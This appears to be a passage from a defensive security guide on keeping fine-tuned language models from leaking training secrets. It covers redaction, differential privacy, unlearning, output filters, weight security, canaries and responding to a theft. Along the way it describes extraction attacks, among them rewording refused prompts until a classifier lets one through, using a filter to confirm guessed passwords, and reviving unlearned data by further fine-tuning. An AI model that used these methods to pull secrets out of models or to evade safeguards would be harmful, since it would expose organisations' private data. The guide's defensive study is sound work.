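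The model's answer may do harm even if nobody uses it in an attack. If someone publishes the model's claim that a third of the staff expect to lose their jobs, employees and customers may believe it, and the company may be able to disprove it only by releasing its real figures. The company also has to be careful about denials, because if it denies every false claim and says nothing about the true ones, the thief can work out which are true, which the stolen model alone could not show.

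## Reducing what the model learns

If the model never learned a secret, the owner doesn't have to worry about who can extract it or whether anyone will believe it. A company mostly determines what its model learns through choices about the data and training method, made before and during training. The earliest choices are the most dependable, because later ones can only reduce the risk from data that the earlier ones let through.

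### Leaving data out or keeping it elsewhere

The surest way to protect a record is not to train on it. If the support desk leaves every ticket containing the payroll server's password out of the training data, no future attack can get that password out of the weights. *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of a small model by asking each for the email addresses of 100 people. The version that had once trained on the addresses gave 42 correctly. The version that had never trained on them gave 13, probably because many addresses can be worked out from a name. An attack raised the first version's total to 63 but did not change the second's.

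Leaving records out also prevents the model from learning anything useful from them, but sometimes training on them wouldn't have helped. In *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026), a small Qwen model answered medical questions worse after fine-tuning on medical text than before, on all four tests. A company should therefore check that fine-tuning on a set of records improves the model before accepting the risk of using them.

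To check that the exclusion worked, the company should search the final training files rather than the database they came from, because copies of excluded records can get in between the two. It can also plant a canary, a made-up record containing a random code, among the excluded records. If the finished model rates that code as far more likely than other random codes, some of the excluded records probably got into training.

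If the assistant needs a document to answer questions, the company can keep it in a store that checks permissions before each search, though this makes the input for each question longer. To test whether the model has learned the stored documents, the company can disconnect the store and give the model their opening lines. If the model continues them accurately, their text has probably reached the training data, perhaps through saved conversations.

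### Redaction

Redaction removes the sensitive part of a record and keeps the rest, so the model can learn how technicians reset an account without learning the password. It works best for values with a recognisable form, such as access keys. Batan Arachchige and colleagues warn that tools for finding names and similar items perform poorly on disguised values and on the formats used in security reports. For example, security staff often put the dots of a web address in brackets to prevent accidental clicks, and a tool that looks for ordinary addresses may miss the altered version.

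Even a good redaction tool will probably miss something. If it catches 95% of passwords and its mistakes are independent, a password pasted into 20 tickets has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of surviving in at least one. Redaction still helps, because models are much less likely to memorise a password that appears once or twice than one that appears 20 times.

Partial redaction can also increase memorisation, as Schwarzschild and colleagues showed in tests with bank codes. If a tool removes a serial number from an employee's message but leaves it in the technician's reply, the model can't copy the number from the message and has to memorise it instead.

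Redaction can remove details that the model needs. If a fix works on only one version of the firewall's software, a model trained without version numbers may recommend it for every version. The company can replace passwords with random values, which preserve the ticket's format and also serve as canaries.

People should then read a random sample of the redacted tickets. If they find no missed passwords in 300 tickets, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the tickets still contain one. With 40,000 tickets, that could still mean almost 400 tickets, so the company should also search them all for every password and key it has on record.

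### Removing duplicates

Removing duplicates reduces the memorisation that comes from repetition, but the usual tools compare whole records or long passages. If twenty technicians paste the same password into twenty different tickets, these tools will keep all twenty tickets. The company therefore also has to count how often each sensitive value appears.

Exact matching also misses near-copies, such as a forwarded email with a new greeting. Liu and colleagues' models could still complete many passages after the researchers had deleted every exact copy, so the search should cover approximate matches too.

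Too much deduplication makes the model less useful. If 500 employees report the same printer fault in almost the same words, keeping only one ticket hides how common the fault is. After deduplicating, the company can list the sensitive values that remain, count the tickets containing each, and redact the values that appear in the most tickets.

### Fewer passes and more general data

Each extra pass over the tickets makes the model more likely to memorise them. Four passes over five tickets that contain the same password expose the model to that password 20 times. Stopping training earlier mainly protects rare details, because the model learns common patterns first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that the usual stopping rule allowed a model to memorise rare secrets, so the company may have to stop before the model performs best on ordinary tickets.

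The company can measure the canaries' exposure and the model's accuracy on new tickets after every pass. It would be hard to justify a last pass that adds half a point of accuracy but raises exposure from 3 bits to 15.

Training for fewer passes over the data does little to hide facts about the organisation as a whole. *Dissecting Distribution Inference* (2022) tested how well the make-up of the training data could be inferred after each pass, and in most cases the risk was already high after the first. The risk fell once the models had trained for too long, but excessive training also makes it easier to tell which individual records a model trained on.

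Mixing general text into the training data makes it harder to identify the subject of the fine-tuning with methods such as the Activation Difference Lens, though Kocher and colleagues could still find traces with another method. Adding this text takes more computing time, and the model may learn the company's material less well. The owner can test how well this hides the subject by comparing the fine-tuned model with its base, as a thief would.

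Adding general text to the training data doesn't remove a password from the tickets. If the model keeps improving on the general text, the company may continue training and so repeat the tickets more often. It should set the number of passes over the tickets separately.

### How differential privacy limits one record

Differential privacy limits the influence of every record on the model, including records that redaction misses because nobody recognises them as sensitive. During training, the program calculates how each record would change the weights, scales down any change above a fixed limit and adds random noise to the total.

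The definition compares training on a data set *D* with training on *D*′, which is the same except that one record has been added or removed. As *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outcomes,

P(training on *D* gives an outcome in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(training on *D*′ gives an outcome in *S*) + δ

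The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can affect the trained model, and a smaller ε gives more protection. δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceeding that limit, often set at one in 100,000 in studies of fine-tuning.

The limit also covers anything that someone later calculates from the model without using the training data. It still holds if a thief queries the stolen model for years, retrains it or compares it with the base model. But the values of ε add up when a company trains repeatedly on the same records. If the support desk releases twelve monthly versions trained on the same tickets, each with ε = 1, simple addition gives a limit of ε = 12 for someone who collects all twelve, or a factor of about 163,000.

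### Why the limit fails for repeated facts

Suppose a ticket contains a random nine-digit code. If the company leaves that ticket out of the training data, the chance that the trained model ranks the code first among all possible codes is one in a billion. Ignoring δ, training with differential privacy at ε = 1 means that including the ticket can multiply this chance by at most e, or about 2.7. The chance stays below three in a billion, so an attacker is very unlikely to recover the code by taking the model's top-ranked guess.

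Now suppose that 20 tickets contain the code. Each ticket can multiply the chance by e, so together they can multiply it by

e^20 ≈ 485,000,000

The limit is now about 49%, which gives no useful protection. To keep the total factor at 2.7, the company would need ε = 0.05 for each ticket, which would require much more noise.

A company-wide weakness is a more extreme case. If 12,000 tickets mention failed updates, the factor is e^12,000, a number with more than 5,000 digits. Because a probability can't exceed 1, a factor this large sets no limit. Differential privacy can therefore protect a password that appears once, but it doesn't stop the model from learning that the company's machines often fail to update.

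These figures show what the guarantee allows, and the model may learn much less. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, trained the small model GPT-2 on made-up facts, such as the capital of an invented country. With ε at 13 or below, it learned none of them, even those that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes. But the training set had only about 580 sentences per pass, so the noise was large compared with what the model could learn from them. It would be much harder for noise to hide a fact that appears in thousands of tickets.

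The company also has to decide what counts as one record. Ramesh and colleagues' main experiments treated each stretch of 512 tokens as one record. If a long incident report fills four stretches and repeats a password in each, the limit for the password is four times ε. Counting all of an employee's tickets as one record gives broader protection but requires more noise.

### What differential privacy costs

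Ramesh and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 355 on AI and science that were not in its original training data. They then had it write articles on the same AI and science topics and used another model to check each claim against the real article. The table shows the average percentage of claims that were correct.

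| Model | Articles about AI | Articles about science |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without differential privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

On the AI articles, the privacy protection removed most or all of the benefit of fine-tuning. The difference at ε = 16 was not statistically clear when the researchers averaged the results by topic, but people who checked a sample also found more unsupported claims. The models made up replacements for what they had failed to learn instead of leaving it out. A support desk would therefore risk giving wrong instructions, although a thief would also get more false answers. The fine-tuning did not noticeably damage GPT-J's existing knowledge.

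*JUMP* (2026) measured how much differential privacy worsens the performance of diffusion language models, which fill in a passage gradually instead of writing it from left to right. A model fine-tuned on scientific papers had a perplexity (lower is better) of 4.66 without differential privacy, 7.05 with ε = 20 and 18.67 with ε = 1. The study also tested an attack that tries to identify which papers the model was trained on. The attack's score (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) fell from 0.675 without differential privacy to 0.520 with ε = 20 and 0.502 with ε = 1.

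At ε = 20, the formal limit for a single record is a factor of 485 million, but the attack did little better than guessing. A weak guarantee may therefore give a company useful protection while reducing the model's quality less than a strong one would. However, that protection depends on the limits of today's attacks, and a thief can keep the model until better ones are available.

Differential privacy also needs more computing, so *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) tested it only on a Llama model with 1 billion weights. At ε = 10, membership attacks on that model performed about as well as guessing.

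Google has used the method for all of a model's original training. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes the model, which is open and has 1 billion weights. Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma* page gives its guarantee as ε of at most 2 for each sequence of text. In Ramesh and colleagues' test, 43.2% of the model's claims about AI were correct, compared with 51.9% for Gemma 3 1B, a similar Google model trained without the protection. On science it scored 39.5%, about the same as a version of GPT-2 released in 2019, before the articles existed.

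VaultGemma's guarantee covers Google's training data, but not the tickets a company uses to fine-tune the model. For a similar guarantee on the tickets, the company would have to use differential privacy in its own training as well.

An owner can check a claim of differential privacy by asking what counts as a record, how the software calculated ε, and how many earlier versions used the same data. If the claim is true, canaries that appear once should have low exposure. If one clearly has high exposure, the software may contain a mistake, and the owner has good reason to delay the release. Low exposure doesn't prove that the guarantee holds.

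### Two models that check each other

In February 2026 a new method offered protection against data extraction with much less loss of quality. Segal, Elovici and Shabtai (2026), in *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility*, split the training data in two and fine-tune a copy of the base model on each half. To choose each token of an answer, the software does the following:

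1. It runs both copies and the base model, and divides each model's token probabilities by that model's typical probability for a token. This keeps one very likely token from distorting the comparison of all the others.
2. In each fine-tuned copy, it keeps the values of the ten tokens that fine-tuning affected most, and resets the others to the base model's values, apart from a small rescaling.
3. For each token, it takes the lower of the two copies' values, then rescales the results into probabilities.

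If a password appears in only one half of the tickets, only the copy trained on that half gives the password's next character a high probability. The software uses the lower probability from the other copy, so the password remains unlikely to appear in the output.

The method guarantees that a token's adjusted value in the combined model is at most e^*k* times its value in either copy after step 2. The software can calculate *k* for any prompt. In a test on mathematics abstracts, *k* was at most 0.004 for 99% of prompts, a factor of 1.004. An older way of combining two models gave 11.6, a factor of about 109,000, although that figure is based on ordinary probabilities, not adjusted values. Segal and colleagues use this guarantee to bound how much an attacker can learn by comparing the model with a similar one that was not trained on the secret.

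They tested the method on models with 7 billion weights, using 3,000 examples in each half and, in most tests, 50 training passes to encourage memorisation. The last column of the table shows how an ordinary fine-tuned model performed on records it had not trained on, which is roughly what an attacker could achieve by guessing.

| Test | One fine-tuned copy | Combined model | Records not used in training |
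|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-digit identity numbers recovered in full | 73% | Under 0.1% | Almost none |
| Average exposure of canaries | 28 bits | 1.4 bits | 1.4 bits |
| Tokens of mathematics abstracts recovered | 84% | 46% | 38% |

The method worked very well for random identity numbers and canaries, which most resemble passwords, but ordinary text from the training data remained somewhat easier to recover than unseen text.

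The combined model predicted new text about as well as a single copy, and slightly better on some data. But each copy had trained on only half of the examples, so this comparison doesn't show what the company would lose by not training one model on all of them. The software also has to run three models for every answer, though Segal and colleagues expect only a modest delay because the three can run at the same time.

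The proof assumes that at least one copy never trained on the secret or an equivalent of it. A password that appears in 20 tickets is protected if all 20 are in the same half, so the company has to find and group them first. Failed updates would appear in both halves, so both copies would learn how common they are. The company can check the split by searching each half for the values it most wants to protect.

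The method also assumes that the attacker can only query the combined model and see its probabilities. A thief who steals the files gets both copies and can run either one without the comparison. For the identity numbers, that would bring the figure back to the 73% in the first column. The method is therefore a good defence against outsiders who can only query the model, but not against someone who has stolen the weights.

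### Unlearning

A company may discover a secret in its training data only after training the model. It can then try unlearning, which is further training meant to remove chosen information from the model while preserving its other abilities. For example, the training might lower the probability that the model outputs a password. Batan Arachchige and colleagues warn that unlearning can also destroy useful knowledge.

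The alternative is to fine-tune the base model again without the record. This is often affordable for a model the size of the support desk's, and it is easier to defend because the new weights never depended on the record. Unlearning makes more sense when the secret was in a large model's original training data.

Neither method changes a copy that has already been stolen or leaked. If a thief took the model in June and the company removes a password from its model in July, the thief's copy still contains the password.

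A thief who gets both versions may learn more than from either one alone. They can give both models the same opening and compare the probabilities of possible passwords. If most passwords are two or three times less likely in the July version but one is a million times less likely, that one is probably the password the company tried to remove. Fine-tuning again without the record can leave a similar difference, so the company should change the password whichever method it uses.

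If the thief has only the later version, whether they can recover the information depends largely on how it became hard to extract. In Li and colleagues' study, the model that gave 42 of the 100 email addresses was first trained on them and then on Wikipedia text, which made it less likely to reproduce them. The researchers then tested whether they could recover the addresses by fine-tuning the model further without using any real ones.

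Researchers asked a model for addresses, kept the 50 answers to which it gave the highest probability, and trained it further on those, whether or not they were correct. The number of correct addresses rose from 42 to 63. On six models from three families, the method added between 6 and 21 correct addresses per 100.

The attack worked without correct guesses at the addresses. The model's score still rose from 42 to about 57 when the researchers used other people's names and none of the generated answers matched an address they were looking for. Training the model on 50 of its own answers, chosen at random, raised the score to 53. The extra training seems to have made the model better at answering this kind of question, which brought out associations it had learned earlier.

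That worked partly because email addresses follow patterns. The effect was much weaker when the researchers paired names with random values, so a random password is probably harder to recover this way. The attacker also needs to know what kind of record to look for and be able to train the model, though anyone who has stolen the weights can train it.

The attack had almost no effect on models that had been through explicit unlearning. The score rose from 71.0 to 71.3 in one case and stayed at 32.0 in another. In the first case, however, 71 of the 100 addresses were still recoverable after unlearning, so the attack had little to revive. Li and colleagues also cite earlier work in which further fine-tuning reversed unlearning.

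An owner should therefore test an unlearned model as a thief would. The owner can use the weights to calculate the probability that the model assigns to the removed secret, then fine-tune a copy on similar harmless records and calculate the probability again. The results can be compared with those of a model that never trained on the secret. If the unlearned model still assigns the secret a much higher probability, it still contains the information.

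### Hiding facts about the organisation

Differential privacy gives no guarantee against property inference, because the attacker wants a statistic about all the records (Suri and Evans, *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, 2021).

*Dissecting Distribution Inference* tested several defences on a classifier trained on census data. The attacker had to tell whether the training data contained equal numbers of men and women or some other mix. An attacker who guessed would be right half the time.

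| Defence | Classifier's accuracy | Attacker's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 82.5% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 1 | 77.0% | 69.3% |
| Same, when the attacker's practice models also use it | 77.0% | 86.4% |
| Giving 40% of records the wrong label | 74.9% | 70.0% |
| Dropping records to balance the sexes | 77.5% | 56.7% |
| Repeating records to balance the sexes | 77.3% | 51.9% |

Differential privacy seemed to make the attack less successful until the attacker trained their own models in the same way. The earlier drop in success probably came from a mismatch between the attacker's models and the target models, and companies often publish the settings an attacker would need to remove that mismatch.

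Changing the mix of records worked much better. Huang and colleagues suggest doing this for language models by dropping records until the share to be hidden matches a public average. Suppose 30% of the support desk's 40,000 tickets concern failed updates and the industry average is 10%. The company would keep about 3,100 of the 12,000 tickets about updates and all 28,000 others. A thief who counted subjects in the model's output would then get a figure near the industry average.

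The company would lose almost 8,900 tickets, or 22% of its data, all about its most common problem. In Huang and colleagues' tests, dropping records reduced accuracy on medical calculations from 37% to about 34% or 35%, which was still well above the 17% measured before fine-tuning. It caused no measurable loss on medical conversations. Repeating the scarcer records instead avoids discarding data but makes those records easier to extract.

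This defence works only for facts that the company has listed in advance. Balancing the tickets about updates doesn't hide a rise in complaints about overtime. Removing a sensitive field isn't enough either, because other fields can reveal the same thing. In *Lessons Learned*, an attack on census data was right 91.5% of the time, and still right 63.5% of the time after the researchers deleted the column it was trying to infer. With training on artificial records, the attack was right 61.5% of the time, but the attacker had not adapted to the change.

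The same researchers tried to remove a fact from finished models. They trained an attacker, then adjusted each model's weights until this attacker could do no better than guess. The models lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on average, but other attackers could still infer the fact. After 15 rounds, each against a different attacker, some new attackers were still right about most or all of the 200 models tested, while others were consistently wrong. Blocking one attacker did not block another because two attackers inferring the same fact relied on different weights.

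Huang and colleagues further trained finished language models, rewarding them for writing about women more or less often until about half the patients in their output were women, whatever the true share. For models trained on whole conversations, an attacker who estimated the true share by counting patients in the output was then off by an average of 13.6 to 17.4 percentage points, up from 3.5. That is about as inaccurate as always answering 50%. The quality of the models' answers barely changed.

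The defence was weaker against shadow models based on word frequency, whose error rose only from 3.3 points to 6.9 or 8.2. The researchers tested no attack that used the weights. A thief who has the weights could look for traces that the reward did not affect. If the company stored the earlier version beside the new one, the thief could do the counting on the earlier version instead. Huang and colleagues' older idea of changing how randomly the model picks its words is weaker still, because anyone running a stolen copy can choose that setting.

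No general defence is known, and there is good reason to doubt that one exists that wouldn't make the model less useful. *Dissecting Distribution Inference* found that more accurate models tended to leak more about their training data, and that adding noise helped mostly by making them learn less. A company can change the few proportions in its training data that it most wants to hide, but a model that learned none of the patterns in its support tickets would be useless to the support desk.

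## Protecting the deployed model and responding to a theft

A company can also protect what its model has learned by adding defences around the running model. Most of them work only while the attacker has to go through the company's software, so they fail once someone has copied the weights.

### Filtering questions and answers

Software around a model can refuse a suspicious question or remove sensitive details from an answer before the user sees it. The simplest output filter compares each answer with a list of the company's passwords and keys. It catches exact copies of anything on the list but misses a password that the model spells backwards or splits between two answers.

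Such a filter can also help an attacker check guesses. If it removes only real passwords, the attacker can ask the assistant to repeat 14 candidates and see which one disappears. The company can avoid this by removing everything that looks like a password, but that will also remove some harmless text.

A language model can catch values that aren't on any list. Batan Arachchige and colleagues extracted technical details from models trained on threat reports, and built a defence called CTIGuardian that uses a language model in this way. A classifier reads each question and refuses those that seek sensitive details, including questions that give a false academic purpose or supply half an address for the model to complete. A redactor then rewrites the answer without IP addresses, email addresses, port numbers, domains or software versions. Both parts run on a general language model that works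 from a few examples, so the company doesn't have to retrain anything.

The researchers labelled 1,000 prompts from each of their two datasets by hand and compared two models as the classifier.

| Classifier's errors | GPT-4o mini | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts let through, APTQA | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Harmful prompts let through, CTI-MITRE | 4.3% | 16.8% |
| Harmless prompts refused, APTQA | 1.6% | 3.6% |
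| Harmless prompts refused, CTI-MITRE | 10.0% | 22.5% |

An attacker can reword a refused question. If each version independently has a 10.4% chance of getting through, there is a better than even chance that at least one of seven versions will. The classifier also can't stop an innocent question that produces a sensitive answer, so CTIGuardian needs the redactor.

Without the defence, the models leaked between 12% and 22% of each type of value. With GPT-4o mini in both roles, the same attack recovered no IP or email addresses and less than 2% of ports and domains. Software versions were harder to remove. One model still leaked 6.7% of them and the other 5.4%, between a quarter and a third of the original leak. An attacker may need only a version number to choose a published flaw. With Mistral, about 10% of versions still leaked.

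Batan Arachchige and colleagues compared CTIGuardian with Presidio, a Microsoft tool that finds sensitive values mostly by their form and replaces them with labels. Presidio leaked more of every type of value. It handled ordinary addresses well but often missed disguised ones, even after the researchers added patterns for common disguises. However, they used Presidio only to clean answers, without a classifier to screen the questions first, so some of CTIGuardian's advantage may have come from refusing questions.

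Presidio changed the answers less. Its versions were over 99% similar to the originals on a measure of meaning, compared with 96% to 98% for GPT-4o mini and 84% to 87% for Mistral, partly because Presidio failed to remove some sensitive values. Its labels also show an attacker what kind of value was removed, while CTIGuardian rewrites the text to hide the gap. The label may be more useful to an honest employee, who could not tell from a smoothly rewritten instruction that a version number is missing.

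CTIGuardian added an average of 2.3 seconds to each answer with GPT-4o mini and 3.2 seconds with Mistral. Both are old models by late 2026, and a current one would probably make fewer mistakes. But a company that uses an outside supplier's model as its redactor sends that supplier every answer unredacted. It can avoid this by running an open model on its own machines.

### Limiting probabilities, queries and keys

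Some services return the probability of each token with the answer. Hiding these probabilities makes it harder for an attacker to rank guesses, and few users will miss them. The attacker can still estimate a probability by repeating a question. If a token appears in 100 of 1,000 answers, its probability is about 10%, plus or minus two percentage points. Estimating a probability of one in a million would take millions of answers. Hiding the probabilities therefore mainly protects secrets that the model ranks highly but rarely outputs.

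Query limits also work best at protecting rare outputs, such as a password that appears once in 100,000 tries. An attacker needs far fewer answers to estimate what share of tickets mention failed updates. In Huang and colleagues' study of medical conversations, 1,000 generated texts were enough to bring the average error below four percentage points on all three models. An employee limited to 200 questions a day could collect that many in five days.

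Someone with ten stolen logins can collect ten times as many answers as someone with one, so the company should also watch for accounts that ask similar questions. A request for 50 fictional support tickets is a warning sign, because employees rarely need them.

Short-lived keys limit how long an outsider can use a leaked key. The xAI key worked for at least 59 days and gave access to more than 60 models. A key that expired after an hour and gave access to one model would have been far less useful, provided the holder couldn't use it to obtain new keys.

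An hour is still long enough for an automated thief to use a stolen key. For *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the security researcher hrbrmstr (2026) left fake Amazon Web Services (AWS) credentials on decoy machines. An operator using six Google Cloud machines stole 53 of them over six days and tried them on Amazon's AI service within ten seconds of each theft. A company should also cap spending on each key and accept the key only from expected machines.

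Training a separate model for each clearance level limits what any one login can reach. The company could train one model on ordinary tickets for all staff and another on infrastructure tickets for the infrastructure team. If both start from the same base model, each may need only a small add-on, which the software loads after the employee logs in. A thief who copies only the all-staff add-on gets nothing from the infrastructure tickets. However, each model is trained on fewer records, which can make it less useful and more likely to memorise them.

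### Changing the temperature

A company can also try to hide facts about its training data by changing how randomly the model chooses its words. The setting that controls this is the temperature, *T*. If the model gives token *i* a probability of *pᵢ*, the software chooses it with probability

*pᵢ*^(1/*T*) / (sum of *pⱼ*^(1/*T*) over all tokens *j*)

At a temperature of *T* = 1, the model's probabilities stay the same. A lower temperature favours likely tokens, and a higher one makes the probabilities more even. Suppose the model gives "her" a probability of 30% and "his" 70%. At *T* = 0.5, it chooses "her" with probability 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.7²), or about 16%. An attacker who counts the model's choices will think "her" is rarer than it was in the training data.

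Huang and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 after fine-tuning it on whole conversations. The table shows the attacker's estimate of the share of female patients.

| True share | *T* = 1 | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1.5 | *T* = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35.5% | 20.0% | 41.5% | 45.9% |
| 50% | 51.6% | 44.7% | 54.2% | 56.6% |
| 70% | 69.6% | 86.9% | 64.5% | 68.7% |

Changing the temperature made most estimates less accurate, but estimates still rose with the true share at every setting. An attacker who knows the temperature could train practice models on known shares, count their output at the same setting and use the results to correct the estimate. Huang and colleagues did not report how the changes affected answer quality, but at *T* = 3.5 a support assistant would probably write nonsense.

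A thief with the weights can run the stolen copy at *T* = 1 and get the estimates in that column without correcting anything.

### Keeping the weights from being copied

The company's best protection for the weights is to let few people and machines read them. Employees who use the assistant need only its answers, and most developers can test it through the interface those employees use. The company can limit file access to a few administrators and the server that runs the model, require two people to approve any copy, and delete old versions from shared storage.

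Limiting how fast data can leave the server also helps, but mostly with large models. Suppose the support desk's server can send at most 10 kilobytes a second, which is ample for text. At that rate, a one-terabyte frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) would take about three years to copy out. The company's own 14-gigabyte model would take 16 days, and a 100-megabyte add-on would take under three hours.

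Encryption protects weights on a stolen disk or in a leaked backup, if the thief doesn't also get the key. But the server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an intruder who controls the server can copy them from its memory. Some newer processors and graphics chips reduce this risk with confidential computing, which keeps the decrypted weights in a protected part of the hardware that even the machine's administrator can't read. The hardware proves cryptographically which software it is running before the owner sends the decryption key.

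This would be useful to a company that runs its model on a supplier's machines, as Fireworks AI's customers do. It has to cover training too, or an intruder can copy the weights before the protection starts. A flaw in the chip or the approved software could still expose the weights, and the hardware doesn't limit what users learn by asking the model questions.

### RAND's security levels and what followed

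The best-known framework for protecting weights comes from RAND (2024), an American research organisation that interviewed 32 experts for its report. The chief executive of Irregular, a security company, co-wrote the report. According to Irregular's summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, the report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and five classes of attacker, and proposes five levels of security. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional opportunists, and level 3 organised criminals and insiders. Level 4 should withstand routine operations by the most capable state hackers, and level 5 those hackers' highest-priority operations.

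RAND wrote its security levels for frontier models, so they fit the support desk imperfectly. It assumes that the weights are large enough to make copying easier to notice or prevent, which isn't true of a small add-on. Its report also excludes training data, partly because developers often collect it from public sources. The support desk's tickets are private and usually worth more to a thief than the weights, so a high security level for the weights achieves little if the company stores the tickets less securely.

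Developers have since adopted parts of the approach. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced stricter protection for the weights, including approval by two people and limits on how fast data can leave. In its February 2025 safety framework, Google DeepMind used RAND's security levels to recommend how well developers should protect models with certain dangerous abilities.

Level 5 was still a goal. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed a national programme to reach it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes more than 50 participants, including AI companies and chip suppliers, working on a standard. In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extended the framework to technical know-how, which an employee can give away in a short conversation.

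Official guidance for ordinary companies was still in development in 2026. In April, NIST, the US standards agency, was still discussing priorities for its AI security profile, along with a separate set of security controls for AI systems, according to the slides for its *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026). Meanwhile, a company the size of the one with the support desk could reasonably aim to defend against the criminals and insiders of level 3, since state hackers have easier ways to learn which of its machines need updates.

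### The Dragos canary study

None of these measures detects an intruder who has already got in. To find out whether outsiders were reading text sent to AI services, the security company Dragos planted canaries in its own prompts. From July to November 2026, its team sent about two million prompts to widely used services (Moore, 2026, *Three breaches, endless leaks*). Each prompt contained unique bait in the form of AWS keys, passwords, web links or computer names (Cornelißen, 2026, *Dragos*).

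The AWS keys worked but opened only empty accounts. Each piece of bait appeared in only one prompt, so if anyone used it, Dragos could tell which prompt they had read, which service it had sent that prompt to, and when.

Dragos found signs of break-ins at at least three companies that run models for others. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reports that the earliest dated from mid-July and that none of the three companies knew until Dragos told them. In the largest break-in, attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including about 200 AWS keys. They tried some of the keys within hours, searched for more credentials and attempted to create their own user accounts. Altogether, the stolen keys appeared in tens of thousands of requests to AWS. The companies also handled real customers'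 prompts, and Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

Some prompts leaked without a break-in. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) describes a marketplace that passes each request to the reseller with the lowest price. Any reseller who switches on logging can read the requests they receive. Some resellers tried to log in to Dragos's test servers. The resellers that Dragos traced seemed to be individuals on home internet connections.

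Privacy settings often did not stop attackers from taking data. Many services offer "zero data retention", a promise not to routinely store prompts and answers after processing them, but attackers at two of the breached companies took some requests covered by that setting. Constantin reports that HD Moore, who leads research at Dragos, wrote that such a setting is no use once an attacker has broken in.

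Dragos sells security products, and outsiders can't fully check its account because it did not name the three companies. But OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many AI services, acted on the account. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says that it removed three of those services after its own investigation. It also withdrew zero-retention status from 125 model connections, some only as a precaution, and notified customers who might be affected. It reported no breach of its own systems.

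The support desk could run its model on its own machines to avoid these intermediaries. The cheapest complete machine that Dragos lists costs $6,950, and Dragos thinks running a model in-house makes sense for most teams only for their most sensitive work.

### What canaries can detect

An unused canary is weak evidence that nobody has read the file, because a canary raises an alarm only when someone uses it. An intruder who copies a recovery plan and ignores the fake key beside it sets off no alarm. If a thief tries 5% of the credentials they find, the chance that every canary goes unused is 60% with ten canaries (0.95^10) and 5% with 60. Careful thieves may also learn to recognise the fakes.

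A visit to a planted link is weaker evidence of theft than the use of a planted key, because software may open a link to check it, whereas logging in with a key is usually deliberate. After OpenRouter's announcement, MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, said that its own security system had extracted links from some requests and opened some of them automatically. Such visits can happen without a theft, though these still broke customers' expectations because some of the requests had the zero-retention setting.

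The company can trace a leak to its source by putting different canaries in the system prompt, the document store, the logs and the training data. A working canary key in the training data can also give some warning of stolen weights. If the model memorises the key and a thief extracts and tries it, the company receives an alert even though it can't observe the stolen copy. But an alert could also mean that the thief found the key in the training files, or that the assistant gave it to an employee who tried it in good faith.

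NVIDIA describes a canary for the model file itself. Pickle, a common format for saving models, can contain instructions that run when someone loads the file, so the owner can add instructions that contact a monitoring server. The alert will not reach the server if the thief loads the file on a machine without internet access. Safer formats hold only data, which protects a company from malicious files but rules out this kind of alarm.

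### Which defences still work on a stolen copy

The table covers defences used before, during and after training. In the weight-access column, "yes" means a defence still works after a thief has copied the weights.

| Defence | Text-only access | Probability access | Weight access | System access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving secrets out of training | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, if they are stored elsewhere |
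| Fewer repeats and training passes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Differential privacy | For rare records | For rare records | For rare records | No |
| Changing the mix of training records | For chosen facts | For chosen facts | For chosen facts | No |
| Two models that check each other | For rare records | For rare records | No | No |
| Unlearning | Partly | Partly | Partly, and only in copies made later | No |
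| Filters on questions and answers | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Hiding token probabilities | No | Yes, leaving text-only access | No | No |
| Query limits | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Changing the temperature | Partly | No | No | No |
| Short-lived keys | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Separate models by clearance | Partly | Partly | For the models not stolen | Partly |
| Permission checks before a search | For connected documents | For connected documents | Not relevant | No, if the intruder bypasses the search |
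| Deleting old conversations | Not relevant | Not relevant | No, if the model trained on them | Partly |
| Encryption and limits on outgoing data | No | No | No, they can only prevent the copying | Partly |
| Changing passwords and fixing weaknesses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the measure in the last row fully protects against every kind of access, because it makes the stolen information out of date. It is also the only one a company can apply after a theft to protect the information already in the stolen copy.

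### Responding to a theft

The company should start these steps in the order below. The later ones can begin before the earlier ones are complete.

1. Revoke every key and login that the intruder may have used, and save the logs before anyone rebuilds the servers. The company should also look for new accounts, since the attackers whom Dragos observed tried to create their own. Revoking the original key would not have closed those.

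2. Replace every credential in the training data, including any in the data for earlier versions of the model. The company should begin with those that open the most and check whether anyone has used them since the exposure began. It shouldn't wait to see which ones the model can reproduce.

3. Treat the rest of the training data as disclosed, since the thief can keep trying to extract it. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, took a similarly cautious view. It advised customers to treat any secret they had sent to three of those models as exposed, although MiniMax said it had found no sign of prompts or answers reaching third parties, apart from the opened links.

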